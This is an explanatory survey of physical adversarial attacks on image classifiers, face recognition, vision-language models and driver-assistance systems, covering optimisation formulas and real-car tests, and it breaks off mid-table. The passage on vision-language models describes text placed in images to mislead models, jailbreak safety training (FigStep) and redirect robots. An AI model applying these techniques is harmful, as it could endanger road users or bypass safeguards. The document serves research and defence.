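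The attacker first chooses a range of transformations, T. For flat pictures, the researchers allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, small changes in brightness, random noise, and any position within the frame. At each step, the program draws a new set of transformations from T at random and applies each one to the current altered image, x′. It runs the classifier on each transformed copy, t(x′), and calculates how the probability of the target class would change with each pixel value in x′. This calculation must run back through the transformation as well as the classifier, which is possible because rotating or rescaling an image makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones. The program then averages the resulting gradients and changes x′ slightly in that direction.

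If y* is the target class and x the original, the method looks for the x′ that maximises

E over t in T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

E stands for the average over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible differences between the two images after the transformation, as the classifier receives them, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. LAB represents colours as numbers so that equal distances look roughly equal to people. A pattern that raises the target's probability from one angle but lowers it from another gains little on average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work across the whole range of transformations.

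In a test of 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target classes, Inception v3 gave the target label to 96.4 per cent of randomly transformed copies and the correct label to 0.9 per cent. It correctly labelled 70 per cent of the unaltered pictures under the same transformations.

For a solid object, x becomes the texture, the coloured pattern that covers the surface, and each transformation is a computer rendering of the object from some viewpoint. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient can still be computed for the texture. Each step used 40 views. In simulated tests on ten objects with 20 target classes each, the classifier gave the target label for 83.4 per cent of views on average, but the rate varied widely between pairings of object and target.

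The researchers then had two objects made on a commercial colour 3D printer. Its colours were inaccurate and varied between prints, so they widened the range of transformations to include errors in each colour channel, along with camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. They randomly chose "rifle" as the target label for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

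| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. Its other mistakes were often close to the target label. After "rifle", its most frequent label for the altered turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster".

The turtle shows that an adversarial object can exist outside a computer. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attack would work in practice, because the test covered two objects and one classifier, the attackers knew the classifier's parameters, and the viewpoints were not a random sample. Athalye and colleagues also found that fooling the classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their examples have visible markings. The method does not guarantee that an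 object will fool the classifier under conditions outside the chosen range.

### Eyeglass frames

A larger perturbation is easier to hide if it covers only a small area where people expect a pattern. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), a year before the turtle, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer.

They first altered face images on a computer, with complete success when they could change any pixel on the face. But those perturbations changed a pixel by only 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. The researchers concluded that nobody could reproduce such a faint pattern on a real face. (Kurakin and colleagues did get faint patterns through a printer. Much of the printing error may be an even shift in colour, which their brightness and contrast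 tests suggest does little harm.)

The frames cover about 6.5 per cent of the face image, and within that area the colours could change by any amount. To compute them, the researchers used a set of photographs of the wearer and looked for one pattern r that works on all of them. To impersonate a target person c, the program minimises

Σ loss(x + r, c) + κ₁ TV(r) + κ₂ NPS(r),

where the sum runs over the photographs x. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it keeps the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. NPS is a non-printability score that rises when the pattern contains colours the printer cannot reproduce, which the researchers measured by printing a palette and photographing it. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ balance the three aims. The program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step,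 because real glasses move on the face. Printing a pair on glossy paper cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers. When they were trying only to avoid recognition, the frames worked on 97 to 100 per cent of photographs in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the standard frames failed completely, but larger ones covering 10 per cent of the image worked 80 per cent of the time. The wearer in that test was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

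Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts succeeded on 88 to 100 per cent of photographs, including one in which a network identified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two succeeded on about 16 per cent. Real systems usually reject matches below a confidence threshold. With thresholds that suited ordinary use, the two weaker attempts never succeeded, and the other four succeeded on 100, 100, 75 and 48 per cent of photographs.

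The attack was tested in favourable conditions, with wearers keeping a neutral expression at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. This is closer to access control at a door than to a street camera. The researchers did not ask other people whether the brightly patterned frames looked suspicious. They also ran a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service, adjusting the patterns according to the confidence scores it returned. All four impersonations succeeded after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but the researchers altered image files, not real glasses, and the service had only ten people to choose from.

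### A sticker that works in any scene

Each pair of adversarial eyeglass frames is designed for one person's face. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printed sticker that an attacker could use without knowing what else the camera would see. Someone could compute the pattern once and share the file for others to print.

They gave up the attempt to hide the change. Many systems process images without anyone checking them, and a person who does notice a colourful sticker may take it for art. The patch replaces part of the image completely, so no limit on the size of the change applies inside it. If p is the patch and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, the program looks for the p that maximises

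E over x, t and l of [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

This is expectation over transformation, except that the average also runs over many background images x. A pattern that depends on a particular background scores badly on the others, so the optimisation produces one that works in almost any scene. Brown and colleagues think the attack exploits how people train classifiers. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

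The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

The researchers pasted patches of various sizes at random positions onto ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each size. One patch was computed on five classifiers together and tested on the same five. Another was computed on four and tested on a fifth that had been left out. Success depends strongly on the share of the image that the patch covers, and fooling most scenes takes far more area than fooling one chosen image. In some 32 by 32 images, an attacker who knows the model can cause some wrong label by changing a single pixel, 0.1 per cent of the area. The patch, however, has to produce one particular label, in any position, on pictures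 its maker has never seen. It still produced the label "toaster" much more often than an ordinary photograph of a toaster at the same size, so it does not work simply because the classifier recognises a toaster in the picture.

There is less evidence that the patch works outside the computer. A third-party phone app also sometimes identified the printed patch as a toaster, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The researchers advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, and they had not adjusted its colours for printing as Sharif and colleagues had. They also expected it to have less effect on an object detector, which would report a toaster at the sticker's position and still find the banana. Hiding or relabelling an existing object requires a different pattern, such as the stickers that other researchers put on stop signs. The patch is also easier to defend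 against because it is confined to one region, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses this to give a mathematical guarantee against patches of limited size.

### Labels that the model reads

The turtle, the frames and the toaster sticker all took many rounds of gradient calculation or queries to design. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues instead stuck handwritten labels on household objects and showed them to OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

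OpenAI's CLIP learned to read by training on pictures and captions from the internet. Some of its internal units respond to the same idea in both pictures and text. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Writing "$$$" over a photograph of a dog activates this unit strongly enough to make the model label the dog a piggy bank. This is called a typographic attack, and it has no effect on a classifier that never learned to read, such as the one that labeled the turtle a rifle.

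To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues had a program write a word at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted an attack as successful if the intended class became the model's top prediction.

| Text written on the picture | Intended label | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
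| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best word the researchers found reached 97 per cent. They had searched for effective words by examining the model's internal units and by trying short class names, so these rates do not describe an average word. Even so, an attacker needs no access to the model and no technical knowledge. The camera is not much of an obstacle either, since people design letters to be legible at different distances and angles and in poor light.

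The mistake does not clearly show that CLIP fails to recognise the apple, because the test forces it to choose from a list of labels that does not include "an apple with a note that says iPod". In informal trials soon after the paper appeared, better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors. Part of the weakness therefore comes from the choice of labels, although a product that sorts pictures into fixed categories would restrict CLIP in the same way. Ordinary perturbations also work on CLIP. *Pixels still beat text*, which compares handwritten class names with computed changes, reports that following the gradient generally made it very easy to change CLIP's classification of CIFAR-10 images from one class to another.

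#### Misleading text on current models and robots

CLIP and similar models now supply the vision component of many systems that answer questions about pictures, so these systems have the same weakness. The largest test with real-world photographs uses SCAM, a collection of pictures with misleading handwritten notes. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the notes lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average across 99 models. Text added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting, so digital tests, which are easier to run, are a fair guide to the physical attack.

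Later attacks use a model to choose the wording. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes an attack in which an image-and-text model writes misleading text for each picture. Another attack, SceneTAP, uses a language model to plan both the wording and where the text will look natural. SceneTAP also misled leading models when the researchers put the text into real scenes.

A note that reads "iPod" gives a model false evidence about an object. A model that follows written instructions may also obey a sentence it finds in a picture. FigStep, an attack described in *QuISE*, turns harmful requests into images of text to get past safety training that covers typed requests.

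When a model controls a robot, a wrong answer can make the robot move incorrectly. *Not What You Asked For* tests printed stickers against a household robot that picks up objects. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites an attack called CHAI, in which text placed in a scene changes what a robot does next. The paper's own attack delays the robot by placing text in view that makes the model reason for much longer before it acts. A robot that reaches the right decision too late can still fail at its task, and a test that counts only wrong answers would miss this.

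Researchers have had some success in finding which parts of a model read the text in a picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces this reading to a set of attention heads in the later layers of CLIP. These components pass information between parts of the image. Switching them off, without retraining, improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 per cent and lowered it on ordinary pictures by less than 1 per cent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) made a similar change to the vision components of several larger models, which then answered questions about pictures with misleading text more accurately.

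The altered models in *Dyslexify* lose the ability to read text. *Dyslexify* recommends them for uses where manipulation is a greater danger than that loss, such as diagnosing skin lesions. They are less suited to a vehicle that has to read speed limits and diversion notices.

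## Stop signs with stickers

Road signs are an easy target for someone who wants to mislead a vehicle, because they stand unguarded in public and drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti on them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers that made a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45". The stickers fooled two classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the car in the experiment only carried a phone that filmed the sign. Autoblog (2017) overstated this result when it reported that the researchers had figured out how to hack self-driving cars.

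### Computing the stickers

The algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations, starts from much the same problem as the 2013 search for ostriches. For an image x and a chosen wrong label y*, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*).

J is the loss for the target label, and λ sets the penalty for large perturbations.

This would produce a pattern for a single photograph, whereas a camera in a moving car sees the sign from many positions. The researchers therefore photographed the sign from various distances and angles and in different light. They added further variety on a computer by cropping the sign at random, changing the brightness and distorting the picture. The loss then becomes an average over this whole collection, Xⱽ:

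E over xᵢ in Xⱽ of [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ)), y*) ].

Tᵢ fits the pattern to photograph xᵢ. If the sign is turned to one side, Tᵢ turns the pattern by the same amount, so one fixed set of stickers has to work in all the photographs. This is similar to expectation over transformation, the method used to make the turtle. But Athalye and colleagues simulated every change of viewpoint, while Eykholt's group also used real photographs, because a simulation can miss subtle physical effects.

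An attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't change the background, so the algorithm multiplies the perturbation by a mask, M. The mask is a grid the same size as the image, with ones where the stickers will go and zeros everywhere else. The researchers shaped the mask like graffiti, assuming that people would see ordinary vandalism and ignore it.

The last term is the non-printability score from the work on eyeglass frames:

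NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of [ Π over printable colours p′ of |p̂ − p′| ].

For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies together its distances from all the colours on a list of printable ones. If the colour is on the list, one of these distances is zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the colour adds nothing to the score. With all the terms in place, the algorithm minimises

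λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E over xᵢ in Xⱽ of [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ].

The position of the mask affects how well the attack works. To find a good position, the researchers first used a mask that covered the entire sign and measured the size of the perturbation with the L1 norm, so that the changes gathered in the few areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. After inspecting the result, they placed a sticker-shaped mask over those areas and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm. They suspect that some of an object's features are strong and others weak for the classifier, and that stickers work best on the weak ones.

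### Tests in the laboratory and from a car

The first of the two classifiers, LISA-CNN, is a small network trained on the 17 most common signs in a collection of US road signs. It labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on a German collection and labelled 95.7 per cent correctly. The researchers had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they replaced those in the collection with US ones.

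They tried three ways of altering a stop sign. The first was to cover the real sign with a full-size poster of a stop sign that had subtle changes all over it. The other two used stickers on a real sign. One set was graffiti lettering that read "LOVE" and "HATE", and the other was an abstract arrangement of black and white blocks.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Five of these were at 5 feet, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees. The range of angles narrowed with distance, and from 25 feet onwards they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone in a car and started filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove towards it along a straight road at up to 20 mph and gave the classifier every tenth frame, because a vehicle's computer would probably not have time to classify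 them all. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

A classifier sometimes misreads an ordinary sign, and counting those mistakes would flatter the attack, as happened with some of the printed photographs described earlier. The researchers therefore paired each picture of the altered sign with a picture of a clean sign from the same distance and angle, and defined the success rate as

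The attack success rate is the share of views in which the classifier gives the altered sign the target label, counting only views in which it labels the clean sign correctly.

If the classifier reads the clean sign correctly in 12 of 15 views, and the altered sign gets the target label in 9 of those 12, the success rate is 75 per cent. The other three views are not counted. Excluding such views made no difference for LISA-CNN, which labelled the clean signs correctly in every view.

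| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Stationary views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | none reported |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary percentage comes from only 15 photographs, so a single photograph moves it by almost 7 points. The graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15 views, and all 5 failures were within 10 feet of the sign. It worked in all 7 views from 15 feet or more, the distances that matter more for an approaching car. Some of the abstract stickers' successes at close range were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37 per cent and "Stop" 31 per cent. GTSRB-CNN usually misclassified the sign with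 much higher confidence, but in two of the three views where the attack failed, it labelled the altered sign "Stop" with 75 and 90 per cent confidence.

The success rate counts only the views in which the classifier chose the attacker's target label. In one view of the graffiti, LISA-CNN labelled the stop sign "Yield". This counts as a failure for the attacker, although a vehicle that acted on the label might not stop. The researchers also faded the arrow on a right-turn sign to make LISA-CNN label it a stop sign. This worked in 11 of 15 views, and in the other four the classifier chose a different wrong label.

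The method also works on objects other than road signs. Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from the printing experiments, labelled a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 views. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker as a cash machine in 10 of 14 views and gave it some other wrong label in the remaining four.

### What the researchers controlled

The attack is white-box, meaning that it relies on knowing the model's parameters. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could get a close copy of a vehicle's model by reverse engineering, and that a defence should withstand the strongest attacker anyway. They tested the stickers only on models whose parameters they knew.

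They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, to match the pictures used to compute the stickers. A vehicle's software has to find the sign itself and will not crop every one so neatly. When the researchers cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign visible, the abstract stickers produced the target label less often, in 70 per cent of cases on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively.

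### The dispute over detectors

A few weeks before the first version of the sticker paper, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that road signs were fairly safe from such attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs with three existing methods: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and the L-BFGS search from 2013. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the pages from two distances, which they considered equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres. The table shows how often the detector they tested, YOLO, found a stop sign.

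| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72 per cent of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to make detection worse. This weakens Lu and colleagues' conclusion that distance destroys the alterations, which they based on seeing no visible effect at 1.5 metres. At half a metre, where the detector worked better, the iterative method cut the detection rate by more than half. A coarser pattern, computed with the fast method against a sign classifier, had a greater effect from further away, lowering the detection rate at 1.5 metres from 30 to 7 per cent.

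The group also stuck printed signs on a real stop sign and drove towards it in a car with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely missed or mislabelled the altered signs. In the worst case, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames, since a perturbation would work only from a narrow range of distances. None of the three methods they tested is designed to make a pattern work from several viewpoints, so the experiment is weak evidence about methods that are. The researchers asked whether someone could build examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions.

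Eykholt's group seemed to have done so with the stickers, but Lu and colleagues were not convinced. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published that October, they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each region. Both detectors found the stop sign in every still picture tested. In the videos, they detected the signs with posters and stickers about as well as the clean ones. The paper gives no frame counts because Lu and colleagues thought the result too clear to need a statistical test.

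Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping. Cutting out a sign exactly and scaling it to a standard size gives the classifier almost the same image whether the sign was near or far, and removes much of the effect of a slanted view. The stickers may therefore never have been tested against the changes of distance and angle they were meant to withstand. The crops were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome. A detector works with larger regions, draws its boxes less accurately and may use the sign's surroundings as evidence, so a pattern has to keep working as the box shifts around it. They also argued that nobody needs a program that classifies neatly cropped road signs, except as part of a detector.

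The objection about cropping is strong, and the later tests with random crops only partly answer it, because every crop still contained most of the sign. The tests with the two detectors are less convincing. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for two small sign classifiers, and there was little reason to expect them to work on much larger models that do a different job. The tests show that these stickers do not transfer to YOLO or Faster R-CNN, but not whether stickers computed for a detector would fool it. Lu's group cautioned that detectors might not be immune.

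### Patterns computed for detectors

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed stop signs from approaching cameras, marked the sign's eight corners by hand in each selected frame, and computed one pattern that lowered the Faster R-CNN detector's stop-sign scores across all the frames. When they added the pattern to new videos on a computer, the detector almost always missed the sign or mislabelled it. Printed versions did much worse, and two of the three patterns they printed had little or no effect when the researchers stuck them on a real sign and drove past.

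The third, far more extreme pattern did work. Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 78 of 209 frames, or 37 per cent, and a clean sign nearby in 151 of 205, or 74 per cent. The clean sign was smaller, at 20 inches across to the altered sign's 30, so the comparison probably understates the effect. The effect also depended heavily on the background. With trees behind the signs, the detector found the altered one in 13 of 77 frames and the clean one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in about half of the frames, including 48 of the 51 taken from close by. Small stickers seldom worked even on a computer, and only when the sign was far away. Lu and colleagues concluded that the way a detector chooses its boxes is a natural defence, since every pattern that fooled one had to be large.

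That same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described stickers that hid a real stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close to it. The blog post *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) put that distance at 3 to 4 feet, too close for a vehicle to react. The note did not fully describe the algorithm or give any success rates.

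Both followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made three changes to the original algorithm. The first concerns the loss. YOLO v2, the version they attacked, divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. If any one of these boxes gets a high enough score for "stop sign", the detector reports a sign. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

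J(x, y) = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, y, f(x)), where y is "stop sign".

The attack lowers the highest stop-sign score among the detector's boxes until it falls below the detection threshold, so the detector misses the sign. The attack doesn't aim for a particular wrong label.

The second change placed the sign at a random position and rotation in the scene during optimisation, because early patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign moved within the picture, as Lu's group had predicted. The third change replaced the penalty on the size of the perturbation with total variation, the smoothness penalty used for the eyeglass frames. This produced smoother patterns than the old penalty, whose blocky patterns worked less well from a distance.

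The researchers tested a pair of rectangular stickers, one above the word "STOP" and one below it, and a poster that covered the whole sign. They filmed while approaching from 30 feet and counted the frames in which the detector did not find a stop sign. They computed the patterns for YOLO v2 and then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to test whether the patterns also worked against it.

| Detector | Setting | Frames missed with poster | Frames missed with stickers |
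|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames, even with stickers that left much of it uncovered. This is good evidence against the idea that a detector's choice of boxes protects it. The figures for transfer are harder to interpret. Unlike the 2017 experiment, this one has no reported results for a clean sign filmed in the same way, so some of the missed frames may not be due to the attack. In the drive-by videos by Lu's group, Faster R-CNN missed an unaltered sign in 26 to 52 per cent of frames. The distances and the signs were different, but a rate of 18.9 per cent could easily be ordinary mistakes. The version of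 Faster R-CNN in this test also reported only objects with a confidence score of at least 80 per cent, which makes it easier to hide a sign.

A third group, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), did include a clean sign. In *ShapeShifter*, they adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN by lowering the loss for the target label in all the proposed regions at once. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the lettering white so that people could still read it. In a car park, they put a printed sign next to a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. They counted any detection with at least 30 per cent confidence, which made the test stricter for the attacker.

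Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It recognised the first altered sign, designed to be detected as a person, as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames. It detected a person in 190 frames and nothing in the other 214. It did not recognise a sign designed to be detected as a sports ball as a stop sign in any of 445 frames, or an untargeted design in any of 367. These are the clearest results in the dispute, but the signs were printed in conspicuous colours that Chen and colleagues admit a person would probably notice.

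The patterns' success depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested seven other detectors on photographs of the signs taken from 15 positions. Six still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted design, and the seventh found it in 12. The person design fooled some of the detectors more often, but three of the seven still found a stop sign in at least 13 of its 15 photographs. An attacker who does not know which detector a vehicle uses therefore cannot rely on such a pattern.

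Stickers can also make a detector report a sign that is not there. In a preliminary test of the 2018 algorithm, Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a small printed pattern on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put the sticker on the camera instead. Its coloured dots are so close to the lens that they appear only as faint blurs, yet an ImageNet classifier gave the intended wrong label in about half of the video frames on average. One sticker affects every object of the chosen type in the camera's view, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

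Whether a hidden sign would make a car drive through a junction depends on the rest of the vehicle's software, which none of these experiments included. Both sides in the dispute expected a car to act on the majority of its recent frames, but they disagreed about whether most frames would identify the sign correctly. The timing of the errors also matters. At 20 mph, a car covers 30 feet in about one second, so the 2018 videos show only the last moments of an approach, and a detector that recognised the sign from further away might already have triggered braking. Researchers later tried similar attacks on commercial cars.

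## Sign and lane attacks tried on production cars

An attack on a production car matters only if it makes the car show its driver the wrong sign or move incorrectly. Two security groups reported such results on Teslas in 2019 and 2020, and a university group later tested several makes under the same conditions.

### Stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed it their own images and read the results. An attacker would not need that access to use the finished stickers against another car.

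One target was Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and relied on cameras alone to find the lane markings. The researchers first tried to hide a real line from the system. Patches stuck around the left-hand line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest set that worked was so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

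The researchers then tested whether the network, which copes well with broken lines, would also accept marks that are not lines. When they added three tiny squares to a camera image, it reported a lane with high confidence. They also put small stickers on the ground at a junction on a real road. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and drove across the junction into the oncoming lane. The report gives no count of attempts, so it is unclear how often the attack works. The researchers blame a design in which steering followed the visual lane result alone. They argue that a car that could recognise the oncoming lane would have ignored the false line.

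The same report describes an attack on the wipers that is closer to the panda example. A network takes the picture from a wide-angle camera and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers could not compute the input gradient because parts of the network were in compiled private code. Estimating it by trial was too slow, since each trial on the car took at least a second. They instead used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with 50 random noise patterns, scores each one, and repeatedly moves every pattern towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version in the whole swarm. The score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, although the picture looked almost the same to a person. For the physical test, the researchers showed computed textures on a television in front of the car, and the wipers started even though the windscreen was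 dry.

Tesla played down both attacks in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the results. It said that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also said the lane attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to The Register (2019). Tesla's security updates in 2017 and 2018 closed the route into the car's computer, but its replies mention no change to the lane recognition.

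### A 35 mph sign read as 85

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) concerns older cars, a Model S and a Model X from 2016. Both had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, with a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

The security company's researchers first built a sign classifier connected to a webcam and designed stickers that made it label a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. The attack also fooled three public networks. When they tried stickers on the Tesla, its display showed 85. They then removed stickers to find out how few were enough. The error persisted even with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. Anyone could have copied this version of the attack without computing a pattern.

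On these cars, the cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which conflicts with McAfee's account. The attack seemed to work only on the first version of this feature, and only after the double tap, so a driver had to accept the new speed while the display showed 85.

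McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing hardware, though Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases. A 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera did not appear to make the mistake, in what McAfee calls very limited testing. Tesla had by then stopped using Mobileye cameras, and its newest models did not seem to read speed limit signs at all.

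Mobileye also told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person into reading 85. If so, the sign is not an adversarial example. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but someone who misread the number as 85 might not notice an alteration either. Testing how people read the sign from a moving car would provide better evidence.

Researchers staged both demonstrations. The companies' statements are only weak evidence about whether anyone has deliberately attacked cars this way on public roads. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report by Tencent Keen Security Lab. McAfee thought an adversary could feasibly cause harm with such an attack, but called its own work "highly academic at this time". Neither statement rests on a published investigation, and when a car misreads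 a sign, there may be no evidence that anyone tampered with the sign.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye. Two demonstrations on one make of car could not show how widely such attacks would work.

### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign attacks on several makes of car in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented in February 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. Earlier academic groups that had tried sign patterns on commercial vehicles had each used a single car model, and one group did not name the model it used.

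The researchers tested hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real sign. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign where there is none. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the makers, they do not name the four cars, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

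Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already transferred to other models in physical tests. One was the 2018 version of the stop-sign stickers, which Eykholt's group had redesigned for detectors. The others came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None of the three groups had released its code, so they rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent. Poor copies alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the cars.

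They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limits, and one could recognise both. This gave five pairings of car and sign, and testing three attacks from two surrogates on each pairing made 30 combinations.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres from the sign, drove past it at 5 mph, and repeated each test three times. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or did not show the speed limit as the car passed the sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

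The table combines the runs for the two surrogates. The second column shows how often each attack fooled other models in its original paper.

| Attack | Original transfer rate | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Car 2, 25 mph | Cars 3 and 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
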